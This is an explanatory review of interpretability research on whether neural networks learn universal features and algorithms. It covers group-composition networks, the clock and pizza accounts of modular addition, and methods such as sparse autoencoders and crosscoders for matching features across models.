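Networks don't simply learn the features that separate the answers best. They learned the standard feature more often than standard-sign, even though the right answer leads its closest rival by 2 points with the standard feature and by 3 with standard-sign, which uses matrices of the same size. This larger lead agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' observation that standard-sign performs better for the same total size of the weights. The 6 × 6 feature would give a lead of 5 points, though its larger matrices may also require larger total weights.

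The number of features varied too. Transformers used fewer than MLPs on average in every group, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues did not establish a cause, and took the result as a sign of some randomness in what networks learn. The gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. One of the MLPs trained on C₁₁₈ used the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and also 56, 20, 2, 24, 44 and 28. The second six are the doubles of the first six modulo 118, if we count a frequency and its mirror image as one. A ReLU distorts waves and so adds overtones, and many of the later entries in the MLPs' lists look like such overtones. If we leave them out, this network used six frequencies, compared with three to five in the transformers.

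The order in which features appeared was only partly regular. In the main model, the sign feature emerged after about 250 passes through the data, and the standard feature after about 50,000. The sign feature also came first on average across the 50 seeds, and it formed early even in small networks that never learned to solve the task. Some of the small networks that succeeded replaced it with a larger feature late in training. In the four MLPs trained on D₆₁, however, the sign feature came first in two, seventh in one and eighth in one. Two of the MLPs trained on A₅ learned the same two features first, but in opposite orders.

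With only four seeds per group, some apparent patterns may be accidents. All eight networks trained on S₆ learned a 5 × 5 feature labelled 5d-b. A relabelling of S₆ exchanges this feature with another 5 × 5 feature, which none of the four transformers learned. Training should be equally likely to produce either feature, so the preference for 5d-b must come from chance or from the particular pairs in the training set.

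### Can the choice of features be predicted?

Chughtai and colleagues describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary but suggest that the initial weights might already contain the winning features. Such "lottery tickets" would let researchers predict what a network will learn before training it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a mechanism of this kind to explain how frequencies emerge in two-layer networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to other groups. They prove that, in their simplified setting, each hidden neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible group representation. For groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the feature that starts out strongest in a neuron wins, and every feature is equally likely to win.

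These results concern individual neurons, but the strong version of universality can still hold for a wide network as a whole. When He and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 15, which has only seven distinct frequencies, the neurons spread almost evenly over all seven. In a network this wide, the seed determines which neuron learns which frequency but hardly affects which frequencies the network learns. Width alone may not be enough, though, because Chughtai and colleagues saw no clear effect of size when they varied the hidden layer of their S₅ networks from 32 to 256 neurons.

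The theory also fails to explain the pattern in S₅. Random initial weights contain a little of every feature, and the share of a d × d feature is d² divided by the size of the group. The 6 × 6 feature thus starts with 30 percent of the embedding and the sign feature with less than 1 percent. On S₄, the group of rearrangements of four objects, He and colleagues found that this initial advantage led their wide networks to learn larger features more often. But Chughtai and colleagues never found the 6 × 6 feature in their trained S₅ networks, where the sign feature was among the most common. He and colleagues used neurons that square their input, trained on every pair and kept the weight vectors at a fixed length, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU neurons, trained on 40 percent of the pairs and applied weight decay. Any of these differences might reverse the advantage.

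In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the general question as open: given a group, an architecture and a training procedure, what is the probability that a network learns each feature? A theorem that answers this would have to reproduce the results of Chughtai and colleagues. The order in which networks learn the features seems easier to control. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses a numerical encoding of the inputs chosen so that networks would learn the features one after another.

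### How far the results extend

Researchers already have the full list of possible features for this toy task, so they don't need a sparse autoencoder to find them or a similarity score to match them. They can therefore be fairly sure that a difference between two networks is real, which makes the S₅ results a solid counterexample to strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. The results are weaker evidence against Bereska and Gavves's version, which covers only core features. The sign feature appeared in all eight of the S₅ networks with published lists, and a defender of strong universality could count it as core. But the standard feature, which the main model relied on most, was missing from two of the eight.

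The task probably exaggerates how much features vary, because any faithful feature solves it completely and a network that has one gains little from the rest. Most features of a language model can't replace each other this way. For example, a feature that detects Korean text can't replace one that detects academic citations, and a model that has to predict both kinds of text benefits from having both. We should therefore expect language models to share more of the features that have no substitute, and to differ most where several features can do the same job.

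The task may also exaggerate how much networks agree on an algorithm. Group composition follows a single exact rule that suits matrix multiplication, which neural networks do well. No such rule is known for writing an essay or summarising a report, where a model can combine many partial strategies. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models on practical tasks, and they note that the small number of features per network may also result partly from their choice of architecture.

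The researchers' practical advice depends less on these uncertainties. The main S₅ model contained two of the six possible circuits, so further work on that model could not have revealed the others. They found the others only by training more networks. They still hope for a "periodic table" of features for real tasks, but one compiled from many models, each containing only some of the entries.

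## Did those networks learn one algorithm or several?

Chughtai and colleagues' case for weak universality depends on the claim that all their networks used the same algorithm. But one study found a different algorithm in networks with the same architecture trained on S₅, and another found two algorithms among networks that add modulo 59. If both are right, similarly trained networks may differ in their algorithms as well as their features. Other researchers have since tried to show that the competing algorithms are one algorithm described in different ways.

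### Neurons that detect cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found neurons that detect which coset an element belongs to. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign feature, whose matrices are single numbers.

A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements in S₅ leave the object in place 5 where it is. Combining any two of them gives another that does the same, so the 24 form a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of places 5 and 1, we get a coset of 24 rearrangements that all move the object in place 5 to place 1. The subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where that object can end up, and every rearrangement belongs to exactly one of them.

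The sign feature involves the simplest cosets. The 60 even rearrangements form a subgroup, and the 60 odd ones are its only other coset. A sign neuron receives +1 from the left input if that input is even and −1 if it is odd. It receives −1 from the right input if that input is even and +1 if it is odd. It then adds the two numbers and applies a ReLU.

| Left input | Right input | Sum | After the ReLU | Combination |
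|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

When the neuron fires, the combination must be odd. When it doesn't fire, the combination could still be odd, because the ReLU turns the −2 in the last row into 0. A second neuron with all signs reversed covers that case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

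The signs of two rearrangements determine the sign of their combination, but most cosets don't combine this way. For example, where each of two rearrangements moves the object in place 5 doesn't determine where their combination moves it. The networks therefore use different cosets for the two inputs. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combination moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The right-hand rearrangement acts first and moves this object to some place k. The left-hand one then moves the object in some place m to place 1. The object from place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when k and m are equal.

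To compare k and m, the neuron gives each place a value. In Stander and colleagues' example, places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The left input contributes the value of m, and the right input contributes minus the value of k. If m and k are both 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If m is 1 and k is 2, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. If m is 4 and k is 2, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, and again only a mirrored neuron can detect this.

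So when a neuron fires, it rules out one possibility, and the output weights lower the scores of the answers that contain it. Together, the neurons for the 25 pairs of places penalise an answer for the objects it puts in the wrong place, so the right answer gets no penalty.

This also explains how two different accounts can fit the same outputs. If every penalty were the same size, the coset neurons would rank the answers by the number of objects in the right place, as the standard feature does. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, so the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues found between the networks' scores and their features don't show which account is right.

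### How strong is the evidence for cosets?

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 in S₅ and 1,455 in S₆) for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's behavior. They measured the fit by adding up the variance within each coset and dividing by the total variance, so a neuron that is constant on every coset scores zero.

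Over 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1. That threshold is loose, because a neuron can meet it when two cosets explain just over half of its variance, or when five cosets explain just over 80 percent. But the vast majority of these neurons scored below one millionth, which is hard to attribute to chance even with so many subgroups to choose from.

The neurons that fit the pattern also produce the networks' correct answers. Deleting every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two fell to 99 and 98 percent. When the researchers kept only neurons that scored below one ten-millionth, many networks failed, but the median accuracy was still 100 percent. The median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons in that test.

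They then altered the networks to test definite predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should prevent matching values from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0 percent. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and it didn't. The most striking test replaced the ReLU with the absolute value function, which turns negative numbers positive instead of deleting them, so each neuron can also perform the function of its mirrored partner. The average loss fell from two millionths to less than one trillionth.

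Stander and colleagues correctly point out that this improvement doesn't follow from the matrix account. But it doesn't contradict that account either, because Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the ReLU neurons multiply. Their formula for the sign feature even consists of two absolute values, each split between a pair of ReLU neurons.

The output weights provide a better argument against the matrix account. Neurons that detect the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81 percent. The correlation is about zero for neurons that detect cosets of different but equivalent subgroups, such as the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place and the one that leaves object 2 in place, even though such neurons often belong to the same matrix feature. A list of the networks' matrix features would therefore miss structure at the level of cosets.

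### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S₅ and concluded that both research groups had identified real properties of the neurons. The neuron with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 illustrates why. These values add to zero, so they form a vector in the four-dimensional space on which the standard feature's matrices act. Multiplying this vector by a rearrangement's matrix shuffles the five values. The first entry of the shuffled vector is the value of m, which is what the neuron receives from its left input. The right input works similarly, with the inverse matrix. So the neuron uses the standard feature's matrices, but only through one entry of a matrix-vector product, and that entry takes just five values, one for each coset.

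For groups like S₅, a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, so that they are built from the entries of one matrix feature and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues call the underlying set of directions a ρ-set. The matrices of a feature rearrange the directions in the set, as the symmetries of a solid rearrange its corners. They found the four corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on S₄, and an icosahedron in the weights of one trained on A₅.

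Their main addition is an account of how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of directions in the ρ-set, including each direction with itself. The standard feature has five directions and so needs 25 neurons. For a circuit that uses the five values above, the total penalty for an answer c works out as:

penalty(c) = sum over the places j of ReLU(v(mⱼ) − v(kⱼ))

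Here v is the value of a place, kⱼ is the place to which the right input moves the object in place j, and mⱼ is the place from which the left input would have to move it to produce the answer c. For the correct answer, mⱼ and kⱼ are equal for every j, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, some of the differences are not zero. The m's and the k's both run through all five places, so the differences add up to zero and at least one of them must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore gets a penalty, even without mirrored neurons.

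The formula also explains the result of the absolute-value test. The positive and negative differences always balance, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles every penalty. If an answer has the objects in places 1 and 2 the wrong way round, the differences are 2 and −2, and the penalty rises from 2 to 4. When the right answer is far ahead, the loss shrinks exponentially with its lead, so doubling the lead roughly squares the loss. Squaring a loss of 2 in a million gives 4 in a trillion, which is within a factor of about ten of the measured value. A circuit built from matrix features should therefore improve too, so the test can't be used to distinguish matrices from cosets. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They repeated the interventions on a network to which the coset account can't apply and got results in the same direction.

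The ρ-sets also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard feature more often than standard-sign. The smallest ρ-set has 5 directions for standard and 10 for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. Wu and colleagues rank all the features by the size of their smallest ρ-set, and the ranking matches how often the networks learned them.

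To test how much their explanation covers, they turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network can deviate from it. If the explanation is good, the guaranteed minimum should be close to the true accuracy and take less time to calculate than checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. For 45 percent of the networks, the program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks departed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of directions had no neuron or because the values of the places differed from neuron to neuron.

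A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence against cosets, because their program may have been too conservative. The dispute over S₅ is therefore only partly resolved. All the networks have neurons that fit both earlier descriptions, but for about half of the networks, researchers don't know how those neurons combine to give the answer.

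### The clock and the pizza

The two accounts of S₅ describe the same neurons, but in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported networks that seemed to compute different things. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can adjust how much weight it gives each input, and the other had fixed attention, which weighted both inputs equally. Both learned to place the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59.

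The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. Zhong's group calls it the clock, and its score for an answer c is:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The network with fixed attention instead seemed to take the average of the two points on the circle. By a standard identity, the midpoint is:

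midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double the midpoint's angle. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, and doubling that gives 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. The numbers 4 and 9 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling gives 390 degrees, which is again 30. All the pairs with the same sum thus fall into two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza. ReLU neurons can double the angle with absolute values, so they don't have to multiply anything. The resulting score is:

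pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows the score of the right answer on a 12-hour dial.

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails when the inputs are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because inputs nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

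Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that their two networks differed. In the network with fixed attention, they isolated each of the main circles and found that the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. When they kept three circles, this network got 91 percent of the sums right, while the one with ordinary attention got all of them. They also measured how a small change in each input's position would affect the scores. The effects are the same for both inputs if an algorithm only adds the two positions, but generally differ if it multiplies them. On a scale where 100 percent means identical effects, the network with fixed attention reached 99 percent and the other 33 percent.

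The finding looked like a counterexample to universality because the two networks had the same task and even arranged the numbers in the same way. They differed more than Chughtai and colleagues' networks, which used different frequencies depending on the seed but appeared to follow the same steps. Even weak universality, as Barez and colleagues define it, seemed to fail. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

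### A template that covers both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us split addition modulo 6 into addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 3. Suppose we want to add 5 and 4 modulo 6. One is odd and the other is even, so the answer must be odd, which leaves 1, 3 and 5. Their remainders when divided by 3 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer must also be a multiple of 3, either 0 or 3. The answer is therefore 3, the only number that meets both conditions.

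The sets in this calculation are cosets too. The six numbers split into {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5} modulo 2, and into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} modulo 3. A neuron can detect such sets if its weights follow a wave of the right frequency. A wave that completes three cycles over the six numbers has one value on the even numbers and another on the odd ones. A wave with two cycles repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value on 0 and 3.

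Modulo 7 this doesn't work, because 7 is prime. A wave with two cycles over the seven numbers is positive on 0, 3 and 4 and negative on the rest. The paper calls this set an approximate coset, because it isn't a coset but the wave has similar values on its three members. A wave with one cycle is positive on 6, 0 and 1. If one neuron supports the answers 0, 3 and 4 and another supports 6, 0 and 1, only 0 gets support from both.

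The general template picks a small number of frequencies at random, creates neurons for each frequency whose waves peak in different places, and adds up the neurons' support for each answer. The clock and the pizza are two ways to fill in this template. The paper compares this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. It also proves that the number of random frequencies only needs to grow with the logarithm of the modulus to give the right answer a clear lead with high probability.

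The experiments cover MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Neurons in the first layer closely followed simple waves, and replacing neurons in all layers with the fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy. In some deeper layers of the transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b.

The most telling result comes from addition modulo 66, where some frequencies correspond to exact cosets. The networks used these frequencies more often than others, which suggests that cosets play a role in the computation and are not just a convenient way to describe waves. The paper conjectures that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. But it tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements, so the evidence doesn't cover many other groups.

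### Did the clock network really use a clock?

Several of the same researchers later went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm at a concrete level too. They looked at all the neurons of a given frequency together. Before the ReLU, each such neuron receives approximately:

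cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine where the neuron's two waves peak. If they are equal, we can rewrite the expression as:

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activations depend only on the midpoint and form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the activations depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's circle at this stage.

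The researchers applied this analysis to the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In both the clock network and the pizza network, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance within a group of neurons, and the activations formed a disc. The researchers then trained hundreds of new networks. In those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention, φ and ψ were usually close to equal. These two designs were about 0.02 apart on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, while each was about 0.1 from a network that simply adds the two inputs' embeddings. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant, so the two designs are very similar but not identical.

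Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, not added together, formed a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same class of solution because a disc is a projection of a torus. They suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one common shape or a projection of it. This is a weak requirement, because the torus contains the full position of both inputs on their circles, so any layer that combines those positions linearly will produce a projection of it.

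The pizza disc in the clock network is more informative, because Zhong's group had not expected it. But the disc only shows what input the neurons receive. It doesn't explain why the two published networks differed so much in their outputs and response to small changes, so the later layers or the attention may still work differently.

### How abstract can a shared algorithm be?

One objection to these attempts is that any two solutions look the same if described abstractly enough. Sun and Toneva (2026) make this objection precise in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat an interpretation of a network as a simplified description of its computation, together with rules for matching parts of the description to parts of the network. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

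They then consider two extremes. In the first, the description gives only the network's outputs and the rules allow any matching, so every circuit that produces those outputs implements it, and all networks that solve the task have the same interpretation. In the second, the description is the complete circuit and the rules allow only one matching, so only that same circuit implements it, and two networks with different weights never share an interpretation. Researchers therefore have to fix both the level of description and the permitted matchings before they can say whether two networks have the same algorithm.

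The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem lies between these extremes. It rules out a network that memorises all the sums, and also one that adds two numbers along a line and subtracts 59 if the total is too large. Either network could give the right answers without approximate cosets, so the template could have been wrong, and it might still fail for some networks. The obvious ones to check are those Zhong and colleagues found with numbers arranged along lines or more complicated curves.

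But the template is too coarse to predict when a network will make mistakes, even though it describes what kind of neurons to look for. Pizza and clock networks both fit it, yet if we remove all but one circle, a pizza network fails on inputs that are nearly opposite each other, while a clock network is equally accurate at all distances.

Sun and Toneva also propose a test, Congruity, for whether two networks share an interpretation, without first working out what it is. The test creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If a network is closer to its own variant only half the time, the activations don't distinguish the two networks and the score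 is 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

The first test used networks whose algorithms were programmed by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

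Another comparison used two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier analyses had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But models in a family also share much of their design and training, so this result doesn't show that the circuits alone caused the difference. Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. Within GPT-2, the score between predicting ordinary text and naming parts of speech was 0.48, slightly higher than the score between two different ways of sorting a list.

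The test also depends on a choice of level, because it allows only linear transformations between networks. If two networks add modulo 113 with completely different frequencies, no linear transformation turns one network's waves into the other's, whereas a network's own variants keep its frequencies. The pair's congruity should therefore be near 0, even though both networks follow the same three steps. If we relabel the numbers separately for each frequency before comparing, as the work on approximate cosets does, the waves coincide and the networks look alike. Neither result is a mistake, because they differ only in whether the choice of frequency counts as part of the algorithm.

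### Which version does this support?

The work on modular addition supports weak universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. The networks combine waves to narrow down the answer, a shared principle specific enough that evidence could disprove it. The work covers more architectures than the original evidence did, and it weakens what had been the clearest counterexample. The networks also share an algorithm in Barez and colleagues' sense if the template is enough to count as one, but perhaps not if the algorithm must also determine how the scores depend on the distance between the inputs.

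The evidence for weak universality is less complete for S₅. The neurons have the same form in all the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, but this doesn't prove that the networks share an algorithm, and the team could confirm their circuit in only about half of them. Their results make it likely that the matrix and coset accounts describe the same mechanism, but don't show that every network uses it.

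These results still don't support strong universality. The template for modular addition picks frequencies at random, so networks that follow it are expected to differ in their features. Networks trained on S₅ also use different matrix features and different subgroups from one seed to the next. The exception is the sign, which appeared in every network that Stander and colleagues trained. This strengthens the case for counting it as a core feature. A researcher who moves from one of these networks to another knows what kind of neurons to expect, but still has to find out which frequencies or cosets they use.

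## How are features matched across models, and what can a match prove?

Researchers have no list of possible features for image classifiers or language models, as they do for group composition, so they compare two models by pairing each feature in one with the feature in the other that behaves most like it. The number of close matches depends on the pairing rule, the inputs and the tool used to extract the features, as well as on the networks themselves.

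### How researchers pair features

Researchers first run both models on the same inputs and record how active each feature is on each input. Every feature then has a list of numbers, one per input. Next, they calculate the correlation between every list from model A and every list from model B:

r(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ)(bⱼ − mean of bⱼ), divided by σ(aᵢ)σ(bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of A's feature i, bⱼ is the activation of B's feature j, and σ is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two features always rise and fall in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling a feature's activations doesn't change the correlation, which is useful because the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary.

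The last step is to choose the pairs. Best-partner matching pairs each feature of A with the feature of B it correlates with most, even if that feature is already paired. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once and picks the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this set without trying every possible one.

The two rules can lead to different verdicts. Suppose each model has three features with these correlations:

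| | B's feature 1 | B's feature 2 | B's feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's feature 1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A's feature 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A's feature 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Under best-partner matching, A's features get partners with correlations of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.30, an average of 0.70, but features 1 and 2 share the same partner, B's feature 1. The best one-to-one matching gives A's feature 2 a different partner, which changes the correlations to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.30, an average of 0.47. If a correlation above 0.7 counts as a match, A shares two thirds of its features with B under best-partner matching and one third under one-to-one matching. Best-partner matching also depends on direction, and starting from B's features gives an average of 0.49.

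Both rules are valid. Two features that correlate this strongly with B's feature 1 must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, so A apparently uses two overlapping features where B uses one. Best-partner matching shows that B has a feature similar to A's feature 2, and one-to-one matching shows that B has no separate counterpart for it. One-to-one matching is therefore the appropriate test of strong universality.

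### The first study of convergent learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, were the first to compare networks this way. They trained four versions of the image classifier AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. They compared neurons in the same layer by their activations on ImageNet's validation images, using both matching rules.

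Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but others had none. The table lists the share of neurons in one network that had no one-to-one counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons without a partner | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

The choice of measure made little difference. When Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

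Li and colleagues suspected that some neurons lacked a partner because two networks can divide the same information among different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. To test this, they predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a reasonably good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspaces, but along different axes.

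This conclusion is well supported only for the first two layers. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers didn't know whether the networks differed or their method was too weak. If superposition occurs in these networks, it also makes neurons a poor unit of comparison.

### Comparing language models

Most later studies therefore match features from sparse autoencoders, but these features are hard to compare when two models split text differently. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every activation belongs to one token. If one model reads "heptagon" as a single token and another as "hept" and "agon", their lists of activations don't line up. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by comparing only models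 that split text identically. For other pairs of models, researchers need a larger common unit. They could take each feature's highest activation within a word, but then they couldn't distinguish a feature that fires on the start of a word from one that fires on its end.

Layers with the same number don't necessarily contain matching features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with a Mamba model, which has a different architecture and 24 layers. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match. The match was usually in a layer with about twice the number, and so at about the same relative depth. Comparing only layers with the same number would have missed many of these pairs.

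When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can also compare their features' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The axes of separately trained models have no fixed relation to each other, so researchers have to compare what activates the features instead.

### Training one dictionary on several models

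Another approach is to build the match into the training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models from a single list of feature strengths:

activations of A ≈ b(A) + f₁d₁(A) + f₂d₂(A) + …

activations of B ≈ b(B) + f₁d₁(B) + f₂d₂(B) + …

Each feature has one strength across both models but a separate direction in each. If its direction in B has a length near zero, the feature counts as exclusive to A. If the two lengths are similar, it counts as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) divides one length by the sum of both and counts a feature as shared if the result is between 0.3 and 0.7. This gave 18,940 features shared between an ordinary language model and one that sends each token through only some of its parts. The ratios usually form three clear groups when a model is compared with its fine-tuned version, but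 they didn't here, so the cutoffs were somewhat arbitrary.

Joint training can produce false shared features. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training favours entries that help reconstruct both models over entries that help with only one. If A has a fur detector and B has a dog detector that usually fires on the same pictures, the crosscoder can merge them into one "shared" feature with little added error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a variant meant to reduce this bias. It reserves 10 percent of the dictionary for shared features and lets them be active more often, which leaves the other 90 percent free to specialise. However, the reserved features must have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two models with unrelated axes.

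The same caution applies here. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found that many features classified as shared had directions with a cosine near zero between the two models, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. That may be true, but we would also expect a cosine near zero for a truly shared feature if the two models' axes are unrelated.

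The opposite error, a false exclusive feature, can arise from the penalty that many crosscoders place on the total size of the features. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to A's activations and one of length 0.5 to B's. Its relative length in B is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so it is shared by the rule above. A crosscoder that minimises the squared error plus a penalty equal to the length shortens each vector by 0.5, or to zero if the vector is shorter than that. The length in A shrinks to 0.5 and the length in B to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to A. Crosscoders that limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size avoid this error.

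In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) extended joint training to DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT, three image models that had learned from different tasks. At each training step, they picked one model at random, turned its activations into feature strengths, and used these to reconstruct the activations of all three. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features fired about equally often in all three models. Because features can fire equally often on different images, the team also measured what share of a feature's firings in each model coincided with its firings in the other two. This share was 27 percent for DinoV2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP.

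Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained separately on each model. Between 23 and 38 percent of the universal dictionary's features had a separately trained counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while none of the random baseline vectors did. They suggest that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. But the unmatched features could also result from the joint objective or from ordinary variation between SAEs.

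### When different features match

A high correlation can also be misleading when researchers pair the features afterwards. One example is the fur texture detector and the dog body detector that Olah and colleagues worried about. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 pictures contain a dog, 50 of which are hairless, and another 50 pictures contain a fur coat. The dog detector fires on all 1,000 dogs, and the fur detector fires on 950 dogs and 50 coats. Their correlation is 0.94, which would pass as a match in any of these studies. On the 100 pictures of hairless dogs and fur coats alone, it is −1. A match holds only for the inputs on which researchers measured it, so they need inputs that separate the likely alternatives.

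Chance can produce matches too, especially for rare features. Wang and colleagues recorded activations on 1 million tokens and had 24 × 24,576, or about 590,000, Mamba features to choose from. Suppose a Pythia feature fires on only three of the tokens. A Mamba feature that fires on one of those three and nowhere else has a correlation of about 0.58 with it. If every Mamba feature fired on a single random token, we would expect one or two to fire on one of those three. Most features fire far more often than this, but the example shows why the best of many candidates can correlate well with a feature even when the models don't share it.

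To estimate how high match scores would be by chance, researchers can build a null baseline by shuffling the order of the tokens for one model and repeating the whole search. Shuffling preserves how often each feature fires and the number of candidates, but removes any real connection between the two models' features. The threshold for a match should be well above the best scores in the shuffled data. When comparing feature directions, researchers can estimate the baseline mathematically. In 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given direction. A common threshold of 0.7 is far above that, although real directions cluster and so agree more often than random ones.

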